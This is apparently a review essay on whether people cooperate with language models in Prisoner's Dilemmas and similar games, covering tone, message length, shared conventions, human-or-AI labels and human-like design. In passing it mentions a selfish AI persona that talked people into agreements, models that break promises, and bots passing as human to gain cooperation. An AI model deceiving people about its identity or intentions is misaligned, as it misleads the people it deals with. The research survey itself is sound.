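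In *Just You, Me, and ChatGPT* (Dempsey, 2026), people played games with payoffs and could write to each other first. In one condition, a language model edited their messages for tone and clarity. The editing made people earn less in trust games, which here include the Prisoner's Dilemma. The loss was largest in Prisoner's Dilemmas where a player had a lot to gain by defecting.

The editing had no overall effect in coordination games, where players do well by making matching choices and have much less reason to mislead each other. It may have helped in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best choice for anyone who expects the other player to cooperate. In an exploratory analysis, editing also seemed to increase payoffs when the original messages were in poor English.

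One possible explanation is that people use the details of a message to judge whether its writer is trustworthy. He and colleagues credited this kind of judgement with most of the benefit of talking face to face. If a language model makes every message sound equally polished and pleasant, honest players may become harder to tell from dishonest ones. The harm would be greatest in games that reward dishonesty. Dempsey's results fit this explanation but don't test it, and the model changed the messages' clarity as well as their tone.

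If the explanation is right, a warm AI may also struggle to gain cooperation, because people may learn little from warmth that any language model can produce on request.

### How people's own tone carries over

The tone people use with an AI may also affect how they treat other people. In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) randomly assigned people to praise ChatGPT, blame it, express anger at it or stay neutral while it helped them with two tasks. Participants then wrote an email without AI to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten to test a product.

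Raters scored 151 of these emails. People who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion in their emails than people who had praised it (2.21 compared with 1.38, p = 0.032). Their emails were also more hostile and showed more disappointment.

The reported differences are between the blame and praise groups, not between either group and the neutral group, so they don't show whether blaming ChatGPT made people harsher, praising it made them kinder, or both. The researchers recruited 200 people and excluded some after random assignment, for reasons such as using AI to write the email. If these exclusions affected some groups more than others, the comparison is less reliable.

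The participants' tone also affected ChatGPT. Raters who didn't know which group an answer came from found that its answers improved more when people praised it or expressed anger than when they stayed neutral. A person's tone could likewise change what an AI says in a conversation before a game, so friendly people may get friendlier replies even if every participant talks to the same AI. This is another reason why a correlation between warm conversations and cooperation wouldn't show that the AI's warmth caused the cooperation.

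Bernays and colleagues didn't measure cooperation. Writing an irritable email to a subordinate is quite different from cheating a partner. Participants also wrote the email right after the conversation, so the effect may not last.

### What a fair test would take

*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes using AI negotiators to test tone. Researchers could set an agent's warmth and dominance separately, change either in small steps and hold both steady over many conversations, which is difficult with people. The proposal covers negotiations between people and AIs and between AIs.

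The same approach would suit a Prisoner's Dilemma. An AI could propose cooperation warmly or plainly, with or without a threat to punish defection. Randomly assigning people to the four combinations would separate the effect of warmth from that of the threat. A third factor could be whether the AI explains the payoffs. The messages would otherwise need to be alike.

A one-shot game would be the easiest place to start. People choose before they see the AI's move, so any difference in how much they cooperate must come from the conversation. A repeated game would also need an AI whose moves don't depend on its tone.

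If the reasoning about the three tones is right, warmth should have its largest effect in the one-shot game, and the threat should matter only in the repeated game. Suppose 45% of people cooperate with a plain AI in a one-shot game and 55% cooperate with a warm AI. Researchers would need about 780 people, half with each AI, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

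## Do message length and mutual understanding matter?

People can cooperate after saying very little. Anwar and Georgalos's human pairs wrote each other a median of two words and still cooperated in 76.3% of rounds. GPT-5.2 wrote much longer messages, and people cooperated with it at least as often. None of the experiments described here varied length alone, so we can't tell from them whether the extra words helped.

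Understanding is harder to study than message length because how well an AI understands a person can differ from how well the person feels understood. Researchers have measured both, but mostly outside social dilemmas.

### Why length is hard to isolate

An AI's longer messages usually differ from its shorter ones in content too. For example, if A means cooperating and B means defecting, an AI could write "I'll pick A" or "Let's both pick A every round. If you pick B, I'll pick B next round, then return to A once you do." The second message is about seven times as long, but it also adds a proposal, a threat and an offer of forgiveness. If it led more people to cooperate, the threat could be the reason, rather than the length. GPT-5.2 put both a promise and a threat into nearly all of its messages before play, so they could not have been very short.

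Time also limits message length. Someone who types 40 words a minute without stopping to read or think can write about 27 words in the 40 seconds that human pairs had before each round, and 80 in the 120 seconds that people had with the AI. Some people may have sent two-word messages because they didn't have time to write more.

The best evidence on the amount of conversation comes from comparing the two groups who talked with the AI. Over seven games, those who could talk only before play had up to 21 minutes of chat and held an average of 6.8 conversations each. Those who could talk before every round had up to an hour and held 15.7. The two groups cooperated almost equally often, which suggests that more conversation adds little after a good start. The experiment didn't vary the length of the first message, so it doesn't show whether a longer one would increase cooperation.

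Anwar and Georgalos advise designers that a clear strategy and consistent behaviour may matter more than rich conversation. Their results fit this advice, but GPT-5.2 was talkative, clear and consistent, so the effects of these features can't be separated. An AI that stated its strategy in ten words might have done just as well.

### Do people trust longer promises?

People seem to trust longer messages from other people more, but they may be wrong to. Chen and Houser (2016), in *Promises and lies*, studied handwritten notes from a three-player game. Players A and B can form a partnership that pays them $10 each. B can then stay with A or take a chance on player C. B earns more with C than with A if C cooperates, but otherwise C takes everything and A and B get nothing. Before the game, C can write B a note.

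Chen and Houser then showed 80 of these notes to 93 students who hadn't played. The students classified each note as a promise or empty talk, guessed whether its writer had cooperated, and were paid for correct answers. Each extra word raised the share of readers who trusted a note by about 0.8 percentage points, much of it because readers were more likely to see a longer note as a promise. Among the notes that most readers considered promises, ten extra words raised trust by only 3 points.

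| Promises | Number | Readers who expected C to cooperate | Writers who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62 | 71% | 58% |
| Longer than the median note | 38 | 72% | 47% |
| Mentioning money | 22 | 71% | 32% |

These figures imply that writers kept 18 of the 24 shorter promises (75%) and 18 of the 38 longer ones (47%). Chen and Houser conclude that length doesn't predict whether someone will keep a promise, because the relationship is not statistically significant once they account for mentions of money and other features. Still, the data give no evidence that longer promises deserve more trust.

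Mentioning money was the best sign that a writer would break a promise, and readers missed it. Chen and Houser suggest that talk of money makes people see the exchange as business and act in their own interest. The same cue would be misleading with GPT-5.2, which mentioned payoffs in most of its turns but rarely defected first.

Length was not randomised here either, and writers may have written more when they had a harder case to make. In some sessions, everyone knew that B had already sent A a message, possibly promising to be loyal. C's notes averaged 14 words in those sessions and 8 in the others, but 52% of Bs took a chance on C in those sessions, compared with 68% in the others. The lower rate was probably due to B's earlier message to A rather than the length of C's notes.

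Length is also an unreliable sign of honesty in other settings. According to BYU Marriott's *Digital Deception* (2013), people who lie in digital conversations write shorter replies than usual, take longer and edit more. In Chen and Houser's game, by contrast, broken promises were longer on average than kept ones (18 words compared with 13), though the difference was only marginally significant.

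Whether people would trust an AI's long messages depends on why they trust long messages from humans. A long message takes a person effort to write, which may suggest that they care about the outcome. An AI can produce 100 words as easily as ten, so people who know this should be less impressed by its long messages. Or people may treat length as a rough sign of a strong argument, in which case they could trust an AI's long messages too.

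Chen and Houser suggest that the ready-made promise in Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game may have failed to increase cooperation because it showed too little effort. The promise was very short, and the sender didn't have to compose it. But it was also impersonal, so its failure doesn't show that effort matters.

To separate the effects of length and content, researchers could have an AI make the same proposal in three ways: in ten words, in 60 words with added reasons, and in 60 words with padding. If people cooperated more after the padded version than after the short one, length itself would matter. If only the version with reasons increased cooperation, content would be the better explanation.

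### A talkative partner in a maze

More words don't necessarily improve teamwork. In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication*, Chen, Fried and Topcu (2024) recruited 150 people to play a maze game with another person, an AI that could talk or a silent AI. The players take turns moving a shared piece towards a treasure. Each sees different walls, and only one sees the treasure.

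In four of the five rounds, teams with the talking AI reached the treasure in fewer turns than teams with the silent AI. Both AIs planned their moves with the same program, so the ability to exchange messages probably caused the difference. The evidence is a little weaker than the reported significance level (p < 0.05) suggests, because the analysis seems to treat a team's five rounds as independent.

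Human pairs were more efficient than either kind of mixed team, even though they wrote much less than the teams with a talking AI.

| Average per round | Person writing to a person | Person writing to the AI | AI writing to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of messages | 7.3 | 9.2 | 17.6 |
| Length of each message | 11.9 or 14.9, depending on the player's role | 11.8 | 25.4 |

Chen and colleagues don't give the unit of length, but the ratios don't depend on it. Multiplying the two rows suggests that the AI wrote about four times as much as its human partner, and that together they wrote nearly three times as much as two humans did. People wrote roughly the same amount to the AI as to another person.

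In the fifth round, a long wall blocked the way to the treasure, so players had to plan several moves ahead. The talking AI did no better than the silent one. Its messages mostly asked for a single move or reported a wall, and Chen and colleagues suspect that such messages couldn't convey a longer plan. If so, sending more messages of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the AI needed to say something different.

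In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, GPT-5.2 nearly always stated a rule for the whole game before play began, which may help explain why one conversation was enough. But the maze players shared a goal and had no reason to cheat each other, so their results show how talk helps partners coordinate, not whether it makes them trustworthy.

### Do people and AIs learn to understand each other?

Two people who keep talking about the same things usually find shorter ways to refer to them. Linguists call these shared expressions conventions. Conventions are a good sign that two people understand each other, because a short label works only if both know what it means.

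Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested whether this happens between people and GPT-5. One player described an abstract figure made of simple shapes, and the other tried to pick it out from ten. The players swapped roles each turn, and both learned afterwards whether the choice was correct. Each figure came up five times over 50 turns. The researchers randomly assigned people to a human or AI partner and didn't tell them which they had. They kept data from 109 participants and also ran games between two copies of GPT-5.

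The researchers measured accuracy, length and how much wording was repeated when the same figure came up again. They calculated this overlap by dividing the number of words the two descriptions shared by the number of distinct words in the two combined. For example, "leaping dancer" and "dancer leaping left" share two of three words, an overlap of 0.67.

| First to last time through the figures | Two humans | Human and AI | Two AIs |
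|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 81% to 93% | 54% to about 70% | 56% to 99% |
| Words per description | 20 to 6 | about 30 by the end | 58 to 56 |
| Overlap with the previous description | 0.23 to 0.43 | 0.23 to 0.30 | about twice the human level by the end |

Human pairs became more accurate, and their descriptions got shorter. AI pairs became almost perfectly accurate, but their descriptions barely got shorter. Mixed pairs improved on all three measures, but ended up less accurate than human pairs had been at the start.

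Long descriptions don't prevent understanding, since the two AIs used nearly ten times as many words as the humans by the end and made fewer mistakes. Mixed pairs seem to have trouble because humans and AIs describe things differently. Humans mostly used comparisons, such as "the ice skater", while the AI mostly described the arrangement of shapes. When describing a figure to a person, GPT-5 also kept no more of its earlier wording if that wording had worked than if it had failed.

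People also wrote longer descriptions to the AI than to other people. They didn't know whether their partner was an AI or a person, so they were probably reacting to its style or its mistakes. People may write more because their partner hasn't understood them, which is another reason why the length of a conversation doesn't show how well it is going.

A second experiment by Jones and colleagues, with 142 people, came as close as any of these studies to randomising message length. Some participants played with a version of GPT-5 instructed to use comparisons, keep descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Others played with the original version or another person.

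The new instructions shortened descriptions in mixed pairs to the human level and made these pairs somewhat more accurate (p = 0.04). Mixed pairs were still much less accurate than human pairs, and the overlap in wording didn't clearly improve. The instructions also changed the kind of description, so the gain in accuracy may not have come from brevity.

Two copies of the short-spoken AI did very well together, so GPT-5 can form short conventions. Jones and colleagues suggest that it forms them more easily with a partner that sees the figures the same way. This may not apply to every model. They cite a similar experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which pairs of AIs failed to form conventions and became less accurate. In another, by Vaduguru and colleagues, conventions emerged between AIs and human listeners after training that rewarded both success and short messages.

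People may understand an AI well in a Prisoner's Dilemma despite the poor results in this game. The players there have only two choices, which already have names, so "let's both pick A" is hard to misinterpret. A rule such as "I'll pick B until you return to A" is harder to understand, but it matters only after someone defects. Misunderstandings are more likely in real negotiations, where people may need to agree on what counts as a late delivery or a reasonable effort.

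### Is it the label or the AI's behaviour?

People may communicate differently with an AI than with a person, either because they know it is an AI or because it behaves differently. In *Human Alignment*, Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025) used a word game to separate these explanations. Two players each write a word at the same time, then try to write the same word in later rounds without reusing any earlier word. If one writes "sunshine" and the other "cellar", they might both write "door" a few rounds later.

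Twenty people each played 16 games. Their partner was either another person or GPT-4o, and the researchers sometimes presented the person as an AI or the AI as a person. After removing incomplete or otherwise unusable games, they compared 89 games between humans with 139 games between a human and the AI.

Players reached the same word in 78% of games with a human and 72% of games with the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they needed more rounds with the AI, an average of 8.4 compared with 6.4 with a human. What the researchers told people about their partner made no significant difference, but it may have had an effect too small to detect with only 20 participants.

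People also chose words less closely related to their partner's previous word when playing the AI. Cazalets and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o chose words closer to the person's than a human would, so people learned to stay close to their own words and let it adapt. Its different vocabulary may also have slowed the games down.

An AI that adapts too readily can therefore change how much its partner adapts. This is harmless in a word game, where both players win if either one adapts enough. But in a social dilemma, people can exploit an accommodating partner, as they did with the cooperative persona in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

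### Feeling heard by an AI

People can feel understood by an AI, at least when they don't know it is one. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, compared messages from AI and humans and separately varied who people thought had written them. The AI's messages made people feel more heard, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But people felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI.

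*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* later summarizes what appears to be the same research, and reports that people felt equally heard by AI and humans when both were accurately labeled. The AI's better wording seems to have roughly offset the negative effect of being labeled as AI.

Later research supports both effects. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a study in which an AI wrote every reply and the researchers randomly labelled each one as human or AI. People found the replies labelled human more empathetic. The more they suspected that an AI had edited a reply labelled human, the less empathetic they found it.

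*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* compared answers that a chatbot and physicians had given on an online forum. Raters gave the chatbot's answers an average of 3.25 for empathy and the physicians' answers 2.60. They also rated answers higher when they believed a physician had written them, by about the same amount whether the real author was a physician or the chatbot. Chatbot answers attributed to physicians got the highest ratings.

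Most of this evidence concerns single replies, and labeling a partner as AI or human may matter less in a longer conversation. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites an experiment in which people who talked about their feelings for 25 minutes benefited emotionally whether they believed their partner was an AI or a human. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) describe research on social support from AI as conflicting, with some studies finding it meaningful and others unfulfilling or inappropriate.

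Feeling heard by an AI doesn't necessarily make people willing to give up money to cooperate with it. Even people who think an AI's empathy is better may prefer to get empathy from a human, as the title of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* indicates. Wang and colleagues' participants rated one persona highest for clarity, then cheated it in most rounds.

Someone who has had a bad week wants a listener to recognise how they feel, but being understood also means something different in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player mainly wants their partner to know that they plan to cooperate and will respond if the partner doesn't. An AI could be very good at recognising feelings without being any more likely to understand a player's intentions.

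### Does feeling understood make people cooperate?

None of the studies described here measured perceived mutual understanding before people made their choices and then linked it to cooperation in a social dilemma. In their closing survey, Anwar and Georgalos asked only about participants' backgrounds. In the March version of their paper, they attributed cooperation between humans partly to mutual understanding, which they had not measured. They dropped the claim in the October version.

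After each word game, Cazalets and colleagues asked players whether they thought their partner had understood their strategy and whether they had understood their partner's. However, the paper doesn't report the answers, and players had no temptation to cheat in the game.

Jones and colleagues reported participants' ratings of how far their partners took their perspective and adapted to them. Participants rated the short-spoken AI much higher than the original, although it was only somewhat more successful. They were also far more likely to think it was human (59%, compared with 12% for the original). The higher ratings could therefore reflect better communication, a more human style or the belief that they were talking to a person.

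People gave all of these ratings after the game, when they already knew how it had gone. Suppose 100 people finish a chat with the AI, and all of them would rate how well it understood them at 5 out of 7. Eighty then cooperate throughout, enjoy the game and raise their rating to 6. The other 20 defect, get punished and lower theirs to 3. A researcher who collected only the final ratings would find that people who felt understood cooperated more, even though everyone felt equally understood when they made their first choice.

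Changing your mind after the game may be reasonable. If you thought you had an agreement and your partner broke it at once, you have learned that you misread them. Your later rating may be more accurate, but it can't explain your first choice, because you made that choice before you learned this. People who cheated may also find it convenient to remember the agreement as unclear.

Researchers could avoid this problem by asking participants between the conversation and the first choice. The question might prompt people to think harder about the agreement, so researchers should ask only a randomly chosen half and check whether the other half behaves differently. They could also test actual understanding by asking participants what the AI will do if they defect, then comparing the answers with the AI's rule.

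Even an early rating could show only that understanding is correlated with cooperation, not that it causes it. To test for a causal effect, researchers could randomly assign some people to an AI that checks their understanding, but the effect might be hard to detect. Suppose the check raises the share of people who understand the agreement from 70% to 90%, and that 85% of those who understand it cooperate, compared with 60% of those who don't. Overall cooperation would rise only from 77.5% to 82.5%. The experiment would need about 2,000 people, split between two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

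Better understanding could also reduce cooperation. Knowing how an AI will respond to defection gives people a reason to cooperate if it will punish them, but a reason to defect if it never will.

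## Does the AI have to seem human?

An AI that can talk and keeps its promises may not need to seem any more human for people to cooperate with it. In the largest experiment on the question, people entrusted no more money to a chatbot with a human-like style than to a plainer one. But no published experiment appears to have randomly varied how human a talking AI seems in a social dilemma, so the effect on cooperation is still unknown.

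The available experiments change either what researchers tell people about their partner or how the AI talks.

### Changing only the label

In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people in the UK play a series of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas without talking. An on-screen label described each partner as a human or an AI bot and gave its gender. In fact, a computer chose every partner's moves at random, so the partners differed only in their labels.

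People also predicted what each partner would do. Someone who defects is exploiting the partner if they expect the partner to cooperate, but may only be protecting themselves if they expect the partner to defect.

| Share of all choices | Partner labelled human | Partner labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 50.7% | 47.8% |
| Defected, expecting the partner to defect | 34.6% | 30.7% |
| Defected, expecting the partner to cooperate | 14.7% | 21.5% |

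The label had little effect on how often people cooperated, but it changed why they defected. With an AI, people were less likely to defect out of an expectation that their partner would defect, and more likely to exploit a partner they expected to cooperate. These changes partly cancelled out, so cooperation was only 2.9 points lower with an AI, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.105).

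If people fail to cooperate with an AI mainly because they want to exploit it, making it seem more trustworthy could reduce cooperation by making them more confident that they can cheat it safely.

The partner's gender made a much larger difference than whether it was an AI:

| People's cooperation rate | Partner labelled human | Partner labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| Non-binary or fluid | 52.5% | 47.5% |
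| Does not identify with a gender | 49.0% | 48.5% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |

People cooperated 6.5 points more with a female AI than with an AI that had no gender, and 8.2 points less with a male AI. So giving an AI a human trait such as gender can raise or lower cooperation, depending on what people associate with that trait.

People also exploited partners labelled female more often than those labelled male, in about 20% of all choices compared with about 11%, counting humans and AIs together. Bazazi and colleagues warn that giving an AI a gender may bring familiar biases with it.

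The machine penalty was largest for female partners, at 7.2 points (p = 0.038). This is weak evidence of a real gender difference, because it was the only significant result among four such comparisons, and a test of all the groups together was not significant (p = 0.49).

Bazazi and colleagues suggest that their overall machine penalty was small because having a gender made the AI seem more human. Their main results can't test this, because even the AI without a gender came with a human-like story. Participants read that each bot, after learning by playing, had to "identify" with a gender, or with none, based on its experience. A better comparison would include a bot with no such story.

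Some participants may also have doubted that the partners labelled human were real, because they met ten partners in quick succession. The researchers added random waits of one to five seconds to make the matching more believable. Any remaining doubt would have made the human and AI labels seem more alike and reduced the penalty.

### The same model under three names

The label seemed to matter more in a small experiment with repeated games. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play three 50-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. They told participants that one opponent was a human, one an AI following rules written by programmers, and one a large language model. But GPT-4 Turbo chose the moves in all three games. Participants couldn't talk with any opponent.

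| Declared identity | Everyone's cooperation | Men's cooperation | Women's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 54.0% | 58.4% | 49.6% |
| Language model | 47.7% | 51.1% | 44.3% |
| Rule-based AI | 47.5% | 42.4% | 52.7% |

The women's rates with the supposed human and the language model are calculated from the overall averages. The paper gives 42.4% for women with the language model, but this doesn't fit its overall average. It is probably a copying error, since the same figure appears for men with the rule-based AI.

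People cooperated about 6 points less with either kind of AI than with the supposed human. When they thought they were playing a human, they also took 14% longer to decide than with the language model and 21% longer than with the rule-based AI.

The size of the penalty is very uncertain. For the language model, the data are consistent with anything from about 1 to 12 points. The evidence that there is a penalty is also fairly weak, because neither comparison with the supposed human (p = 0.026 and 0.029) would remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons.

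The differences between men and women are even less certain because each group had only 15 people. If one man switched from always defecting to always cooperating, the men's average would rise by almost 7 points. All the participants were between 18 and 29, and 23 of them used language models almost every day, so they weren't typical of the public.

Repeated play also makes the label's effect harder to interpret, because GPT-4 Turbo could respond to each participant's moves. Someone who defected early because they distrusted machines might have provoked more defection from the model, and then cooperated even less. The random moves in the experiment by Bazazi and colleagues prevented this feedback.

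### Why betrayal by a language model felt worse

In interviews after the games, people described the two AIs very differently. They thought of the rule-based AI as a mechanism and often defected early to see how it would respond. One participant said they felt nothing when it betrayed them because its choices were just code.

Some participants were more careful with the language model. One worried that defecting would lead the model to label them a traitor, and another wanted to make a good impression so that it would learn to cooperate. People were angry when it defected. One participant, who had cooperated in the final round when the model defected, called it "very clever".

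In a questionnaire, 25 of the 30 participants said they condemned betrayal by the language model more than betrayal by the rule-based AI, and 26 said they had punished or rewarded the language model more. They had to choose one of the two, so the answers don't show how strong the feelings were. The questionnaire also left out the supposed human, so it can't show whether people judged the language model as harshly as they would a person.

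Still, the interviews suggest a drawback to seeming human. People expected more humanlike behavior from the language model than from the rule-based AI, yet they cooperated with both at almost the same rate. Jiang and colleagues think these expectations encourage cooperation at first but make betrayal more disappointing. Cooperation with the language model fell sharply after about round 15, which fits this account, though the researchers didn't vary how often it defected.

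### What disclosure can cost

Before language models were in wide use, *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) found that bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate. This advantage disappeared when people learned they were dealing with a bot. Playing with cooperative bots over time did not remove people's initial bias against them.

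This created a dilemma for companies. In its summary of the research, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* gives the example of a help desk, where a bot might solve problems faster if it passed as human. The researchers leave society to decide when transparency matters more than efficiency.

Disclosure doesn't always lead to low cooperation. Participants in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment knew the talking AI was a machine and still cooperated with it readily. Those in Wang and colleagues' experiment knew the fair persona was a machine too, and cooperated with it nearly as much as with a human. But Anwar and Georgalos had no group that believed the AI was human, so disclosure may still have lowered cooperation in their experiment.

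The drawback of being known to be an AI may also depend on what the AI offers. Yin and colleagues found that people felt less heard when they knew a message came from AI, which could matter more in emotional support than in a game played for points.

Jiang and colleagues point out that hiding an AI's identity to gain cooperation is risky, because people may lose trust if they discover the deception. Designers can also encourage cooperation openly. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, cites Makovi and colleagues' finding that rewards and punishments can reduce people's bias against partners they believe are machines. Changing the incentives may therefore produce some of the cooperation that designers hope to gain by making an AI seem human.

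### Warmth, competence and empathy

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, studied the effects of changing an AI's language rather than its label. Each of the 115 participants had 18 short exchanges with a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0, and all of them knew it was an AI.

The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence for about half the participants. For the rest, they varied its cognitive empathy (working out what someone else thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Written instructions to the model set each quality at a minimal, medium or maximal level.

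After every two exchanges, participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the ratings rose between the minimal and maximal levels.

| Quality increased | Seemed human | Trust | Felt close to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 | +0.76 |
| Competence | no clear effect | +2.31 | +0.41 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | no clear effect | +0.27 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 | +0.24 |

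Competence had by far the largest effect on how much people trusted the chatbot, but no clear effect on how human it seemed. Sharing people's feelings made it seem more human but didn't make people trust it more.

Moving from the minimal to the medium level produced most of the gains. A chatbot instructed to be cold or incompetent can put people off, but that doesn't mean extra warmth would help an ordinary chatbot.

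The instructions also changed more than one quality at a time. Raising the chatbot's competence made people rate it 0.86 points warmer. The instructions for cognitive empathy raised ratings of cognitive empathy by only 0.31 points, but ratings of competence by 0.80. So people may have trusted this version more because it seemed more competent rather than because they felt it understood them.

The topic also affected how human the chatbot seemed. In the warmth and competence group, it seemed more human to people randomly assigned to discuss healthy living or relationships than to those assigned biology or American history (4.09 compared with 3.32), but trust didn't clearly differ.

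The experiment collected ratings rather than decisions with consequences, and trusting a chatbot's explanation of biology is different from trusting a partner who could gain by cheating you. It therefore shows how language can shape impressions, but not whether people would cooperate more.

### A more human chatbot in six countries

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States to one of four versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. All participants knew it was a language model. The experiment included a decision with real stakes.

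The researchers varied two sets of features:

- Design: the more human version had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The other had a robot emoji and a neutral, consistent style.
- Sociability: the more sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other kept to facts and tasks.

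After talking with an AI about everyday matters such as food, participants played a trust game in which they could entrust up to 100 points to it. Those who had talked with the most human-like version rated it 0.39 points more human on a five-point scale than those who had talked with the least human-like one. They also wrote more messages, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But the two groups entrusted almost the same number of points to the AI (d = 0.002, p = 0.97).

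The study was large enough to rule out an average effect on trust as small as 0.2 standard deviations, so it is better evidence than a small study that found no difference. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because the chatbot seemed more human but no more competent or better aligned with people's goals. This fits the strong effect of competence that Kadambi and colleagues found.

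The average may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, people who talked with a more human-like version said they trusted AI more and were more likely to see it as a friend. In Japan, the human-like design without the added sociability lowered people's reported trust in AI and their reported willingness to use it again.

These country results are exploratory. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between two groups, but not one much smaller. The Brazilian and Japanese findings on trust are also based on what people said, not on how many points they entrusted.

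The trust game measures whether people are willing to rely on an AI, so it can't show whether an AI has to seem human for people to cooperate with it. Karpus and colleagues found that Americans expected AIs to cooperate about as often as humans but exploited them anyway. A human-like style might reduce that exploitation without changing how much people entrust to the AI. Researchers could test this by reversing the roles, so that the AI trusts the person first and the person decides how much to return.

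The conversation was also unrelated to the game. The chatbot didn't propose a plan or promise to return any points, as it might before a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Did cooperation require human-like cues?

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that cooperation with their AI "did not require anthropomorphic cues, emotional language, or repeated reassurance". In their view, cooperation required a chance to agree on a rule and an AI that did what it said it would.

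The evidence about repeated reassurance is good, because one conversation was enough. The claim about emotional language is also reasonable if it means that an AI doesn't need much of it, since GPT-5.2 rarely used any. But either feature could still help, even if it isn't necessary.

The claim about anthropomorphic cues is too strong. GPT-5.2 spoke fluent first-person English, answered questions and made a commitment in nearly every turn. These are features of human talk even when they express no feeling. Anwar and Georgalos did not test an AI that could explain its plans without these features.

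Their group without chat doesn't fill this gap. People sometimes cooperated with the silent AI, so a machine can get some cooperation without human-like language. But chat gave the other groups both information about the AI's plans and human-like language, and either could have contributed to their higher cooperation.

The comparison between versions of GPT-4o has a similar limitation, because even the least human-like version held a fluent conversation in the user's own language. In an earlier study with 1,100 people in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked what had made a chatbot seem human or not. People most often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32.1%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24.4%) and how fast it replied (22.5%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Any good chatbot may therefore already have much of what makes an AI seem human, even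 without a name or emoji.

Researchers could properly test whether human-like cues are necessary by having the same AI follow Tit-for-Tat but explain the strategy in different ways. An impersonal version could write, "This program chooses A in round one and then repeats the participant's previous choice." A first-person version could write, "I'll choose A first, then copy what you did." A third version could add a name and a warmer tone. All three would answer the same questions and give the same information. If people cooperated as much with the impersonal version as with the other two, that would be good evidence that human-like cues are unnecessary.

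### Easier coordination or unearned trust?

The best argument for human-like talk is that people already know how to use it. They can ask what a partner plans to do, object, or suggest an alternative without learning new commands. People often asked GPT-5.2 about its plans, so they evidently wanted more than a fixed announcement.

Some evidence suggests that a more human way of talking can help people work with an AI. In the picture-matching game by Jones and colleagues, people did somewhat better with the version of GPT-5 that described figures more like humans do. An older experiment by Kiesler, Sproull and Waters, which Bazazi and colleagues cite, found that a human-like discussion with a computer made people more willing to cooperate with it.

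Neither result shows that an AI needs a human name or expressions of feeling. The version of GPT-5 that did better was also briefer, and a discussion can help because of what the partners agree on. These findings support letting people talk to an AI in ordinary language, but not the much stronger recommendation to make it seem as human as possible.

The main concern about human-like talk is that it could make people trust an AI that doesn't deserve it. In ratings collected by Kadambi and colleagues, warmth increased trust. There was no sign that this effect depended on the chatbot's competence (p = 0.90 for the interaction), so an incompetent chatbot could apparently gain trust just by being friendly.

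Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth reduced frustration with the chatbot on average, and that its effect on how human the chatbot seemed did not clearly depend on the chatbot's competence (p = 0.15). These results provide little support for their suggestion that people may see through friendliness without competence, which they base on the claim that it made the chatbot seem less human and more frustrating.

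A dishonest AI can also talk people into agreements, as Wang and colleagues' selfish persona did. But people broke most of those agreements themselves, so agreeing did not mean that they trusted the AI.

When money is involved, people may be harder to win over than their ratings suggest. The most human-like chatbot in the six-country experiment gained no extra points in the trust game. Anwar and Georgalos also mention an experiment by Bogliacino and colleagues in which people used AI-generated promises more often but believed each one less, so overall trust stayed about the same as with human communication. People may discount promises that are easy to produce.

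This finding offers only weak reassurance about more serious decisions, because Schimmelpfennig and colleagues studied short conversations about everyday topics. They warn that their results may not apply to medical or financial advice, or to someone seeking emotional support in a crisis. People might also come to trust a human-like AI gradually over weeks of use.

Designers have better evidence for making an AI competent than for making it seem human. Anwar and Georgalos cite Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI to humans only when they consider it more capable and don't feel they need personal treatment. An AI that states a simple rule and follows it may meet both conditions in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A clear rule might not be enough in a negotiation over someone's job or medical care, where people may want personal treatment.

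## How differently do AI models communicate?

Most experiments with people have used only one language model each. Anwar and Georgalos used GPT-5.2, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used GPT-4o. People might respond differently to a model that talks differently, so it matters how typical these models are.

Language models share some habits, such as reassuring the people they talk to. They differ in how much they write, how human they sound and how often they break promises. A model's instructions, the language it uses and the earlier conversation can also change its style.

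### Four similar models from 2024

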